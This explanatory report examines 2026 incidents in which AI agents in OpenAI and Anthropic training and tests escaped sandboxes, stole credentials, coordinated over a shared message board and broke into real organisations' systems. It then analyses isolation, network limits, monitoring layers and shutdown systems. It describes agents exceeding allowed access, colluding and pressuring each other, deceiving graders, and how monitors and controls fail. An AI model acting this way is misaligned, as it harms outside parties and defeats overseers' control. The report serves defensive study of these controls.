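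Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents did not need access to such a service. They could ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox to put a package in a read-only location. This would have stopped the agents from leaving files for one another or making the service fetch things. It would also be slower, and at the scale of RL someone would have to automate the approvals. The approval program would be another shared service, though much simpler to defend.

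The guiding principle is least privilege, which means giving each workload, service and person only the rights needed for the current job. A shared credential almost always violates this principle, because it must carry enough rights for the user who needs the most. Agents used OpenAI's shared credential for the package service to build the first message board, without exploiting any flaw. Sharing also makes it harder to tell which run did what. A separate credential for each run that expires when the run ends avoids both problems.

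Standing privileges are rights that stay in force whether or not anyone needs them. One training task required an agent to edit a post on a locally hosted social media site to show a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment and discovered that its browser was running with full administrator rights, which editing a post does not require. It used those rights to take control of the machine and change the time, and it earned a reward.

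Least privilege limited the damage from one stolen credential at Hugging Face. A GPT-5.6 agent stole a temporary credential from a production server and could use it to read information about that server and its workload. The system blocked the agent's attempts to list resources across the wider cluster and read the cluster's stored secrets. Other agents found more powerful credentials elsewhere in the company and got much further. Containing the attack would have required similar limits on every credential within an agent's reach.

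### Separating tasks from one another

Protecting the host is not enough if agents on different tasks can communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents on the July message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Together the agents reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that risked failing their own task but gave the others information.

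Communication between agents undermines several other controls. A company limits how long each agent can work and how much computing power it can use, but agents that share results can pool those allowances across separate evaluations. Deleting a sandbox after each run normally erases whatever the agent learned there, but notes in a shared service remain for the next agent. Evaluation results also become hard to interpret, because a score meant to measure one agent working alone may reflect the work of hundreds.

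Agents can also pass goals to each other. OpenAI describes an agent that was going to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognising that this would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Even an agent with fairly good judgement may act differently when others press it to continue. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

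For some tasks, OpenAI deliberately lets a model delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an official tool. The isolation boundary should then surround the whole team rather than each agent, and separate the team from agents working on unrelated tasks.

Micro virtual machines on the same host are not completely isolated from each other, because they share its hardware. A task in one can affect how quickly the processor or storage responds, and a task in another can measure the difference. This weakness is called a timing side channel. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that OpenAI's agents used one in tests to communicate without a network connection or shared file.

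According to 虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), most of these channels were slow and hard to use, and in most of the communication experiments researchers had told the agents where to look or given them a code for the messages. The channels are therefore a much smaller concern than an open message board. Even a slow channel could carry a password, though, which may be all that another agent needs. The most reliable remedy is to run sensitive tasks on separate physical machines, although this leaves some of the hardware idle. OpenAI has added checks that look for attempts to use such channels.

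### OpenAI's requirements before and after July 2026

Before the incident, OpenAI controlled the network separately from the containers. The network rules varied by dataset and workload, and some tasks had access to a browser or the package service while others had neither. At least some containers ran on a virtual machine, the layer that two agents took over on July 9.

Bhardwaj's talk presented micro virtual machines as OpenAI's approach to agent sandboxes, yet on July 20 OpenAI had to order every workload in its research container system to use one. The company had probably already built the stronger sandbox but not made it compulsory for research. The technical report only partly supports The Stack's earlier conclusion, based on OpenAI's first disclosures, that the sandboxes were not the problem. Agents reached the internet through the package service, but they had also broken through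 the sandbox boundary.

The July 20 order was an emergency measure and applied to spreadsheet tasks as much as to hacking tests. OpenAI's longer-term design has three parts:

- High-risk or untrusted model code must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- Two separate sets of network controls apply to it, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces any supporting service that the code can still reach.

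The rule's scope depends on what counts as "high-risk or untrusted". The August 18 post treats all model-generated code as untrusted, which makes the rule about as broad as the July order. A narrower reading would let a team classify an office task as low-risk and run it in a weaker sandbox. That would be a mistake, because the May 8 escape attempt came from an agent working on a spreadsheet task.

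According to 虎嗅网, by October OpenAI was still using containers to restrict access to files and processes, while micro virtual machines separated the task from the host, and network and cloud access controls lay outside both. OpenAI wrote in August that moving research to the stricter environments meant "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several independent layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not expose everything. OpenAI's revised design relies on this approach, and the company's technical report warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust. The calculation below uses hypothetical figures to show how much the protection depends on the layers being independent.

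Suppose an agent must defeat both the sandbox and the network controls to escape, and has a 1% chance of defeating each in any given run. If the two failures are independent, the chance of escape is 1% × 1% = 0.01%, a hundred times lower than with either layer alone.

Now suppose both layers allow requests to the same package service, and the agent has a 1% chance of taking over that service, which would get it past both layers. The chance of escape becomes 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0001), or about 1.01%. The second layer then adds almost no protection, although neither layer has become weaker. The July 9 escape through the package service was similar, because agents in intact sandboxes could also reach the service.

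Layers can fail together even if they share no service. They may run the same version of a kernel, accept the same administrator's password, or depend on settings that one person got wrong. An agent skilled enough to defeat the sandbox is also more likely than average to defeat the network controls. If its chance of defeating them is 50% once it is past the sandbox, the chance of escape is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%, which is fifty times the figure for independent layers.

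The chance of an escape also grows with the number of runs. If each run has a 0.01% chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape in 1,200 runs is about 11%. If each has a 1% chance, an escape is practically certain. Both figures assume that the agents do not help one another, so the risk could be higher in real runs where agents share a message board.

None of these probabilities is known for a real system, and a company could easily produce a reassuring number by multiplying guesses. It is more useful to list what the layers have in common and remove as much of it as possible. OpenAI's design does some of this by placing network controls outside the sandbox and trying to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries. Cybersecurity experts quoted in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) would go further and test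 the models with the strongest cyber capabilities in an air-gapped environment, which has no outside network connection. An air gap can also fail, for example if someone connects the wrong cable, but a flaw in a package service would not be enough to cross it.

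## Cutting off and limiting network access

A model in an air-gapped environment cannot install new software or look anything up, and much research requires one or the other. Companies therefore choose among several levels of network access, often separately for each workload.

### Levels of network access

| Level | Research it permits | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Live internet | Realistic tests of browsing and hacking; tasks that need current information or online accounts | The model can affect real systems and use credentials that people have exposed online |
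| Approved destinations only | Tasks that depend on a few known services | An approved service may pass requests on to other places, or store messages for other agents |
| Package mirror | Ordinary programming, which depends on installing packages | Agents may take over the mirror and use any connection it has |
| Offline web cache | Searching and reading the web as it was when someone copied it | Stored pages may contain answers or working credentials; a wrong setting may leave a live connection open |
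| No network | Mathematics, self-contained programming, and work on files supplied in advance | An agent may escape to a host machine that does have a network; some tasks may lack something they need |

These levels restrict access only as well as the services that provide them. In July, workloads that OpenAI had placed at the package-mirror level reached the live internet.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately allowed live internet access in a cybersecurity test that began on July 25. OpenAI (2026) explains that the institute wanted agents to find their own tools, as a human attacker would. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments. Their instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify what they could do on the open internet.

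The institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. That model reused a credential that another company's agent had left exposed, registered accounts with outside providers, and made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. The attempt failed, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the activity within about an hour. The agents already had the access they needed, so they could do all this without any barrier failing.

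Limiting agents to approved destinations helps only if those destinations can't be used to reach others. OpenAI's technical report describes a case from May 26 in which agents in a training workload could reach Hugging Face through the company's web cache. The agents found six exposed user credentials and used them to set up a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched other pages for them. One of their first requests through it was a Google search for a file they wanted. Approving a site that runs its users' programs can therefore give agents access to almost the whole internet.

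The web cache in that case could fetch pages from the live internet, and it passed on requests that changed things on other sites as well as requests to read them. Readers can therefore tell little about a service's safety from the word "cache" unless the company also specifies whether the service can go online and whether agents can use it to change things on other sites.

The term "package mirror" is similarly ambiguous. Strictly, a mirror holds copies of packages that someone has already downloaded. OpenAI's package service also fetched packages when agents asked for them, so it needed an internet connection. If a separate machine had filled the store in advance, staff would have had to do more work to keep it up to date. Agents that took over the store would not have gained internet access through it, but they could still have left each other messages there.

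### Direct and indirect access

An agent has direct access if its sandbox can open a connection to an outside server. Indirect access takes at least two connections, one from the sandbox to a permitted service and another from that service to the outside. Engineers can rule out direct access by checking the rules on the sandbox's own connections, but to rule out indirect access they have to follow every chain of connections that starts at the sandbox and work out whether an agent could make each service along the way forward a request.

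OpenAI's July workloads had no direct internet access, but the rules allowed the sandboxes to contact the package service and the package service to contact the internet. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but together they left only the service's own software between the agents and the internet. That software was supposed to send only requests for packages. Agents found flaws that let them make it send other requests, a kind of weakness called server-side request forgery, and this gave them indirect access to the internet.

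A failed attempt does not prove that such a path is closed. On July 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt package service failed. But the service was still connected to both the agents and the internet, and agents got out through it two days later.

Agents can also use indirect access to get further into a company's network. On June 12, agents made the package service send a request to one of its own internal interfaces, which responded. Internal systems often trust requests from one another more than requests from a sandbox, so a service that forwards an agent's requests can give the agent access it would not have from the sandbox.

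Letting agents only read from a shared service would help, but even reading can send information. A request for a web page includes the page's address, and an agent can write a message into that address. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example, based on behaviour it saw in training, in which one agent puts an answer and a question into a web address and other agents find that address on a shared index page. To stop this, a company also has to prevent requests from leaving traces that other agents can see.

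### OpenAI's replacement design

The new design in OpenAI's technical report limits network access at three points. When a program in a sandbox tries to contact an outside server, controls at the sandbox should block the request unless the server is on a short approved list. If the agent has taken over the sandbox, a second set of controls in the cluster's infrastructure should block the request. Both sets also limit which internal systems the program can reach. Traffic leaving the cluster must then pass through a gateway, a machine that connects one network to another, where independent firewalls enforce the same limits.

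One advantage of blocking all destinations except those on an approved list is that people soon notice a forgotten rule, because it stops a job they are waiting for. On a network that permits everything except listed destinations, a forgotten rule leaves an opening that nobody notices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April.

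OpenAI bars high-risk or untrusted workloads from direct and indirect internet access. They can use at most a cached web service, and only if a specific workflow needs it. The August design allowed other research workloads to fetch live pages through the same service if staff approved the individual case. In October, OpenAI removed that option for frontier training.

Workloads also must not be able to change the gateways and firewalls that limit them. On July 19, agents created public entry points, which showed that they could edit the network boundary. The next day OpenAI added controls to prevent the creation of such entry points and deleted the private links between its container system and the web cache. If cluster administrators can change the boundary, it offers little protection against an agent that has gained administrator access. The controls on the boundary therefore have to sit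 outside the cluster, and the passwords and keys for changing them have to be out of the agent's reach.

The last part of the design is detection, which includes checking approved connections for intrusions, data leaving the network and unusual traffic volumes. OpenAI also wants an alert for every attempt to get around the restrictions, even a failed one. A refused connection can be an early warning, since the agent that was blocked by the outbound controls on July 9 went on to find another way out. It is not proof of an escape attempt, because ordinary software often contacts outside servers to check for updates, but staff can list the harmless cases in advance and should look into the rest.

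OpenAI says it aims for even a compromised cluster to have "minimal, if any, paths outward". That is weaker than saying there will be none, and probably more honest. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company does not yet consider full isolation possible, because tests need some outside connections to run and to let staff watch them.

### The offline web cache

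Under the policy OpenAI announced on October 23, frontier models in training browse and search a stored copy of the web. The company also uses simulated versions of the internet, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (2026). OpenAI intends to keep the policy until better safeguards are in place.

Little needs to change for the agent. It still sends a search or requests a page, and the tool still returns text, but the tool gets that text from storage instead of contacting the site. If the page isn't stored, the request fails. A cache that fetched missing pages from the live internet would be more convenient, but it would bring back the indirect path that the policy is meant to remove.

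Ammon News calls the decision notable because people at AI companies had insisted that such isolation was almost infeasible. It cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that keeping data centres separate from the internet would practically require research teams to work inside them. Adler was describing a much stricter measure than OpenAI's policy, which cuts off the models in training but still lets staff reach the data centres from elsewhere. His objection is a good one against air-gapping every research cluster, but it is much weaker against an offline web cache.

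The cache's pages are only as recent as the last copy, so a model can't practise following a developing news story or checking whether a software bug is still open. OpenAI can refresh the copy, but each refresh needs a machine that goes online, and someone has to keep that machine separate from the agents.

A stored copy is also less realistic. Real sites change during use, return errors, require logins and block automated visitors. A model that has practised only on stored pages may handle these things badly once customers use it. The UK institute accepted the risks of live access for this realism, and Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk.

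The largest loss is probably in tasks that require the model to act, because it can't book a ticket or send a message through a stored page. A simulated site can accept the booking without affecting anyone, but engineers have to build it. Live access is also risky. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around sites' restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9. As reported, OpenAI's rules apply to frontier training and Anthropic's to internal evaluations.

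A model trained only on copied or simulated websites might also learn to treat real ones as simulations. This risk has not been measured, but models have already mistaken real systems for simulations and done damage as a result.

### Tests that were online by mistake

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into simulated machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company that runs such tests for AI developers, supplied the environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

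After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in all:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and found a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
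- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry that it took to be simulated. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

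The incidents occurred in only six of 141,006 runs. The earliest dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

OpenAI's models also reached the internet in Irregular's tests. In one, the fictional target's name again matched a real web address, and the model broke into the real site through a basic weakness, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Anthropic later extended its search, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* reports that all four incidents Anthropic found came from evaluations built by the same partner. One supplier's mistake can therefore affect several AI companies at once, even if each has secured its own network.

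The false statement in the instructions probably made things worse. Mythos 5 first reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of statements, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the network settings are wrong. In that case, the statement would be false and would give the model a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

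### Wrong settings and defeated controls

A simple attempt to contact an outside server from inside the test environment before the run would have revealed the open connection at Irregular. The same check in OpenAI's July sandboxes would have shown that the direct connection was blocked, as intended, but would not have revealed the path through the package service. Finding that path required someone to study how the service worked and look for flaws in it.

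The two failures also required different levels of skill. OpenAI's agents had to find unknown flaws, whereas Claude used access that was already open and then exploited weak passwords and other basic weaknesses. A wrong setting is therefore dangerous even with a fairly weak model, and a low score in cybersecurity tests does not justify skipping the check.

An incident caused by a wrong setting can reveal a problem with the model as well as carelessness by the company. On July 30, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, but by August 31 it was describing them as both. It thought the models might have interpreted evidence in a way that let them go on believing they were in a simulation, and that they had been willing to take harmful actions to solve a narrow task. The later view fits the evidence better, since Opus 4.7 kept going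 after it had recognised that its target was real.

Some cases fall between the two. In the September 20 escape at OpenAI, the filter on name lookups was misconfigured, but the agent still had to find the gap and exploit it. Anthropic also found misconfigurations in its own sandboxes that models had exploited, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

The requirements for restarting a halted workload depend on whether a setting was wrong or agents defeated a control. Staff can quickly correct a wrong setting and confirm the fix, but they have to keep checking because people change settings all the time. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. By default, the only outside connection they should allow is to the model itself, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the test environment. If agents defeated a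 control, checking the settings is not enough because they may have been correct all along. The company has to remove the vulnerable service or put another barrier behind it.

### Impossible tasks and probing

Restricting a network can break tasks that depend on it. The agent with the impossible spreadsheet task on May 8 reasoned for a long time before it tried to get out through the package service. OpenAI's review of training found that agents probed their surroundings especially often when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or not working. Agents were sometimes rewarded for this probing, so training on broken tasks could also reinforce it.

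Another case from May, however, is evidence against leaving the network open. On May 13, an agent with web access through the cache needed a protein database file that another agent in the same experiment was also missing. It searched public sources without success, then used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to keep looking. Web access had not made the task possible, and it gave the agent more places to search and a credential to misuse. Similarly, in Irregular's tests, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model both had an open internet connection, and both turned to real systems after failing to reach their simulated targets.

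The best data on difficult tasks come from ExploitGym. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board in July. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

This is strong evidence that stuck agents did most of the looking for help, but much weaker evidence about network limits. ExploitGym tasks are hard because the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in software, and they are not supposed to need the internet. The dataset's creators had warned that some tasks might have no solution, but nobody has shown that all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible. Agents on hard tasks also tend to work for longer, and OpenAI found that agents that used more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. The 93% figure therefore does not separate the effects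 of difficulty and time.

We also can't tell from this what the agents would have done with an open network. An experiment could test that by giving agents the same tasks with and without a necessary file, and with and without internet access, and counting how often they probe. Until someone runs it, the May cases support only the conclusion that a missing file can lead an agent to start probing, whether or not it has web access.

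Companies can reduce the problem by checking the tasks. Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle before they run it. In the spring, it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use because they had problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings and rewards for cheating, and it reinstated them only once they were fixed. Such checks cannot catch everything. OpenAI says unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to guarantee, at the scale of its training, that a model can solve every task in the intended way.

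OpenAI is therefore also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This needs some care, because a model rewarded for giving up may learn to call difficult tasks impossible.

The move to an offline web cache makes both measures more urgent. Any task written for the live web may depend on a page that nobody stored, so a company that switches all its frontier training at once could make many tasks impossible on the same day. Before restarting a run, staff should check that the cache contains the files and pages the run's tasks need, and remove any tasks that still require a live service.

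## Monitoring a model's activity and stopping a run

When isolation and network limits fail, the company has to notice, decide whether the problem is real, and stop the run before the agents get much further. In 2026 OpenAI failed at each step. It did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, it let a run continue after staff investigated a warning in June, and in September it could not stop a run promptly even though it detected the escape within minutes.

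### From a token to a page

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it calculates a very large set of intermediate numbers, called activations. An activation classifier checks these numbers for signs of a given behaviour, such as an attempt to get round a restriction. In the system that OpenAI described on August 18, these classifiers run on every token that a monitored model produces. This probably adds little computation compared with the rest of the monitoring, because the model has already calculated the activations.

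A high score sends the case to automated investigators rather than alerting a person. The investigators use more computing power at each stage. They examine the agent's tool actions, whatever reasoning is available, and the full sequence of activity for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The sequence matters because many steps in an attack are harmless by themselves. An agent usually lists the files in a folder to learn what is there, but doing so may be part of an attack if it has just found someone's password.

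OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) divides the system into numbered layers. Layer 0 is the classifiers, also called activation probes. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, layer 3 is an automated investigation, and people come after layer 3.

If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it issues a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The teams have 30 minutes from the alert to rule out a false alarm.

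OpenAI has a separate target of issuing the alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging the activity. Neither target limits how long an agent can misbehave before the monitors detect it, so OpenAI can meet both and still miss an incident that the monitors never detect.

OpenAI had already built monitors that act sooner. In a July 20 post about an internal model that worked for long periods, OpenAI described a monitor that could automatically pause the session and alert the user, who could let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a mode in which another model reviews commands that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

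Pausing first and asking later is harder in training than when a user is present. A false alarm delays a user by a few minutes, whereas a large training run may have thousands of attempts under way with nobody watching any one of them. But because nobody is watching, an automatic pause is also more valuable.

### Which workloads OpenAI monitors

OpenAI's two accounts of its monitoring before the incident do not quite agree. In the August 18 post, OpenAI said its efforts focused especially on internal deployments of frontier models and frontier RL training runs. In the later technical report, it said the focus was internal coding use "rather than research workloads".

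This matters because the first message-board notes, in May, came from training runs. If monitors covered those runs, they either missed the notes or produced warnings that nobody acted on. Otherwise, monitoring covered less of training than the August post suggests. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI did not count an experimental research model's runs as frontier runs, but then that category excluded the model that most needed monitoring.

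The August rules depend on whether a workload uses tools and on how capable the model is. In the longer term, OpenAI aims to monitor every workload that connects a model to tools.

Tool access is a sensible threshold, since a model without tools can only produce text. The capability threshold is more debatable. A model weaker than Sol is less likely to break out of a sandbox, but it could still use an internet connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems that way, using fairly basic techniques.

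### The cost of monitoring a run

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so the total compute that monitoring adds is unknown. A spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers.

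The effect on a single run depends on how much of it is inference. A hypothetical RL run might use 700,000 chip-hours to attempt tasks and 300,000 to update the weights. If every task involves tools, monitoring adds 20% of the 700,000, or 140,000 chip-hours, which increases the run's total compute by 14%. At a hypothetical $3 per chip-hour, monitoring would add $420,000 to a $3 million run.

If the company has no spare chips, a run that would have taken 30 days takes about 34. If only half the inference involves tools and the company monitors only that half, the overhead falls to 7%. An evaluation consists almost entirely of inference, so its overhead would be nearly the full 20%.

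Four extra days seem worthwhile compared with the 11 days for which OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September. But monitoring uses resources on every run, including those in which nothing happens, so it is tempting for the company to cut back on it when chips are scarce.

### False alarms when the behaviour is rare

Suppose agents make 1,000,000 task attempts in a day, and in 10 of them an agent does something staff would want to stop. The table uses hypothetical accuracy figures, none of them from OpenAI, for three successive layers of review.

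| Layer | Real cases it passes on | Harmless attempts it passes on | Real cases remaining | False alarms remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation classifiers | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 |
| Model-based reviewer | 95% | 2% | 8.6 | 200 |
| Investigative agent | 95% | 2% | 8.1 | 4 |

The classifiers in this example are fairly accurate, but more than 99.9% of what they flag is harmless because harmless attempts far outnumber harmful ones. No team could read 10,000 alerts a day. Two more layers would reduce the number reaching staff to about 12, two-thirds of them real.

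Each layer also misses some real cases. The classifiers alone would catch 90%, while the full system catches 81%. OpenAI could catch more by making the later layers less strict, but people would then be paged more often at night.

If the behaviour is much rarer, a larger share of the alerts will be false. With one real case a month instead of 10 a day, the same system would produce about 120 false alarms that month and still have a 19% chance of missing the real case. Staff who have dismissed 120 alerts in a row may check the next one less carefully.

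Running a classifier on every token makes false flags harder to avoid. If a classifier wrongly flagged only one token in a million, and its errors were independent, a 50,000-token attempt would have about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. To be useful, the classifier therefore has to be extremely accurate on individual tokens, or the system has to combine scores over a longer stretch of tokens.

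The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the layers make unrelated mistakes. In a hacking evaluation, nearly every attempt is an attack, so the monitors have to recognise attacks on the wrong target, and the same features may mislead both the classifier and a reviewer. False alarms are therefore likely to be most common in the workloads where a real escape is most likely.

### Behaviour monitoring and security monitoring

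The classifiers and investigators monitor the model's behaviour through its activity, reasoning and commands. Security monitoring, which companies had long before they had AI agents, records events on the computers. Those events would be much the same if the attacker were a person.

| What the company monitors | Typical warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour | Reasoning about how to get past a restriction | Workloads that nobody connected to the monitors; what a program does after the agent has started it; coordination that looks harmless in each separate run |
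| Networks | One machine contacting many others; unusually large transfers | Misuse of a connection that the rules permit |
| Identities, meaning the accounts and credentials that people and programs use | An account making requests it does not normally make | Misuse of a credential that the agent is supposed to have |
| Hosts | A program gaining administrator rights | Actions that need no special rights; anything on another company's machines |

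For example, agents built the first message board with a valid credential, so there was little for security tools to flag, but their reasoning was quite open. The agent that wrote the first note on May 12 reasoned that other agents might have the file it needed and that it could reach them by leaving a message.

OpenAI also found that models were highly explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive an automated grader about how they got an answer. Some tried to erase or alter their own records. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, which is reassuring because behaviour monitoring is of little use if the agent can edit the logs.

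A company could lose this advantage if it penalised a model during training whenever a monitor objected to its reasoning, because the model might learn to hide that reasoning and keep misbehaving. In its October account, OpenAI treats monitoring models without creating this incentive as a separate problem.

Security monitoring has the advantage of not depending on the model's candour. All three alerts that brought in OpenAI's responders, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, came from the infrastructure. But none of them led OpenAI to discover the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. Much of the attack took place on other companies' machines, where OpenAI had no sensors.

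OpenAI is extending its security monitoring. It is setting a common minimum standard for all research environments, which covers identities, networks and the software that manages the machines. It is also installing more sensors on hosts and running automated checks to see whether controls still work.

It is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when somebody touches them, such as a fake password left where only an intruder would look. Decoys should produce far fewer false alarms than a classifier, because an agent doing its assigned task has no reason to touch them.

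### The June, July and September responses

The June 27 alert is the clearest case of staff detecting a problem and then making a bad decision about it. OpenAI's responders found that agents in the ExploitGym run were using the package service to get into the network as well as to exchange messages, but the on-call staff let the run continue.

Agents had gained administrator rights over the service the previous evening. They did not run their own scripts on it until early on June 29, so there was still more than a day to prevent that. Instead, the activity continued until it crashed the service on July 4.

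Part of the explanation may be that ExploitGym was a hacking test. Staff who trace suspicious scanning to a hacking test still need to check whether the test was supposed to scan that network, but it is easy to stop investigating once the source looks innocent.

The UK AI Security Institute did better on July 28, when it contained its agents about an hour after noticing what they were doing. Its detection was weaker, since the test had already been running for three days and some of the activity may have gone unnoticed for that long. The institute also had an easier decision than OpenAI's staff had in June, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident a week before July 28 and nobody needed persuading that agents in a test could attack real systems.

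On September 20, an agent in training got through OpenAI's misconfigured filter on name lookups, which translate web addresses into numerical ones. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after that.

The alert came in half the time that OpenAI allows. Under the August rule, staff should then have paused the run within 30 minutes of the page, but they took five times that long, possibly because the person who acknowledged the alert thought the automatic shutdown had worked.

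The automatic pause in OpenAI's September guidelines would not have fixed this, because it applies only to alerts that nobody acknowledges. An acknowledgement shows only that a person has seen the alert. A better rule would keep the alert open until the system confirms that the run has stopped producing output, and call more people if the run continues.

### Who may stop a run during an alert

Under the arrangements in OpenAI's technical report, staff who receive the most serious pager alerts can end the experiments concerned. They do not need to prove that something is wrong, and under the 30-minute rule, doubt is a reason to stop.

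On June 27, on-call staff knew roughly what the agents were doing, and the run continued. Under the new rule, the same facts should have led to a pause, because nobody could have called the alert a false alarm.

Some news reports have made the rule sound stronger than it is. The Next Web reported that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time, but under OpenAI's rule, people are expected to stop it, and they may be asleep, unsure or mistaken about whether somebody else has already done so.

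On September 2, OpenAI told two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, that its engineers were developing automated shutdown. The letter answered questions about the July incident, as The Next Web (2026) reported, and at that time people still made the decision to pause. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) confirms the plan from the letter. The September 20 run, less than three weeks later, evidently had some form of automatic shutdown, but it did not work when OpenAI needed it.

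The eventual aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, with milder responses for lesser ones. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that must lead to escalation, including attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between runs, and bypassing another organisation's security controls. It also plans to specify who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It makes sense to give these powers to different people, since an on-call engineer should be able to stop a run alone in the middle of the night, but a restart can usually wait until morning.

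Software that is allowed to stop runs will often stop them wrongly. At the hypothetical rates used earlier, this would happen four times a day. Losing an hour of one job each time would be a nuisance, but if every false alarm stopped all frontier training, somebody would soon switch the system off. Automatic stopping is therefore practical only if the company can halt one job without disturbing the rest.

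### Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company had built by early November. The system tracks model workloads across OpenAI's research infrastructure and can pause or stop them. It covers data processing and the sampling that agents do for training and evaluation.

The most detailed description of how it works comes from the Chinese news site Ifeng, in 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Every job has an identifier, and a halt goes through these steps:

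1. A monitor examines the model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, it either raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for model output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether it still has permission.
4. The engine refuses the request, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

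The design relies on the fact that an agent can't do anything new without getting its next step from the model. Responders therefore only have to cut off the model's output. They don't have to find the machine where the agent's code is running, or take control of it from an agent that may have administrator rights there.

The whole process takes at most 35 seconds from the halt order. The delay comes from the permission check, which caches each answer for a short time to avoid looking it up again. A job that had permission a few seconds ago may therefore keep it until the cached answer expires. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually make the stop immediate.

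Thirty-five seconds matters when many agents are involved. At a hypothetical 50 tokens a second, one agent could write 1,750 more tokens, enough for several commands, and 1,200 agents could write about two million. Still, 35 seconds is a great improvement on September 20, when the run continued for about 257 times as long.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engine rejects all requests that depend on it until the service returns. Engineers call this failing closed. By contrast, when the September shutdown failed, the run continued.

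Because Control Room fails closed, a fault in it could stop OpenAI's frontier research even if no model is misbehaving. A few such outages at bad times would create pressure for exceptions, which would bring back the problem the system is meant to solve. OpenAI says it built the system to keep working when other systems fail, which should make outages less frequent.

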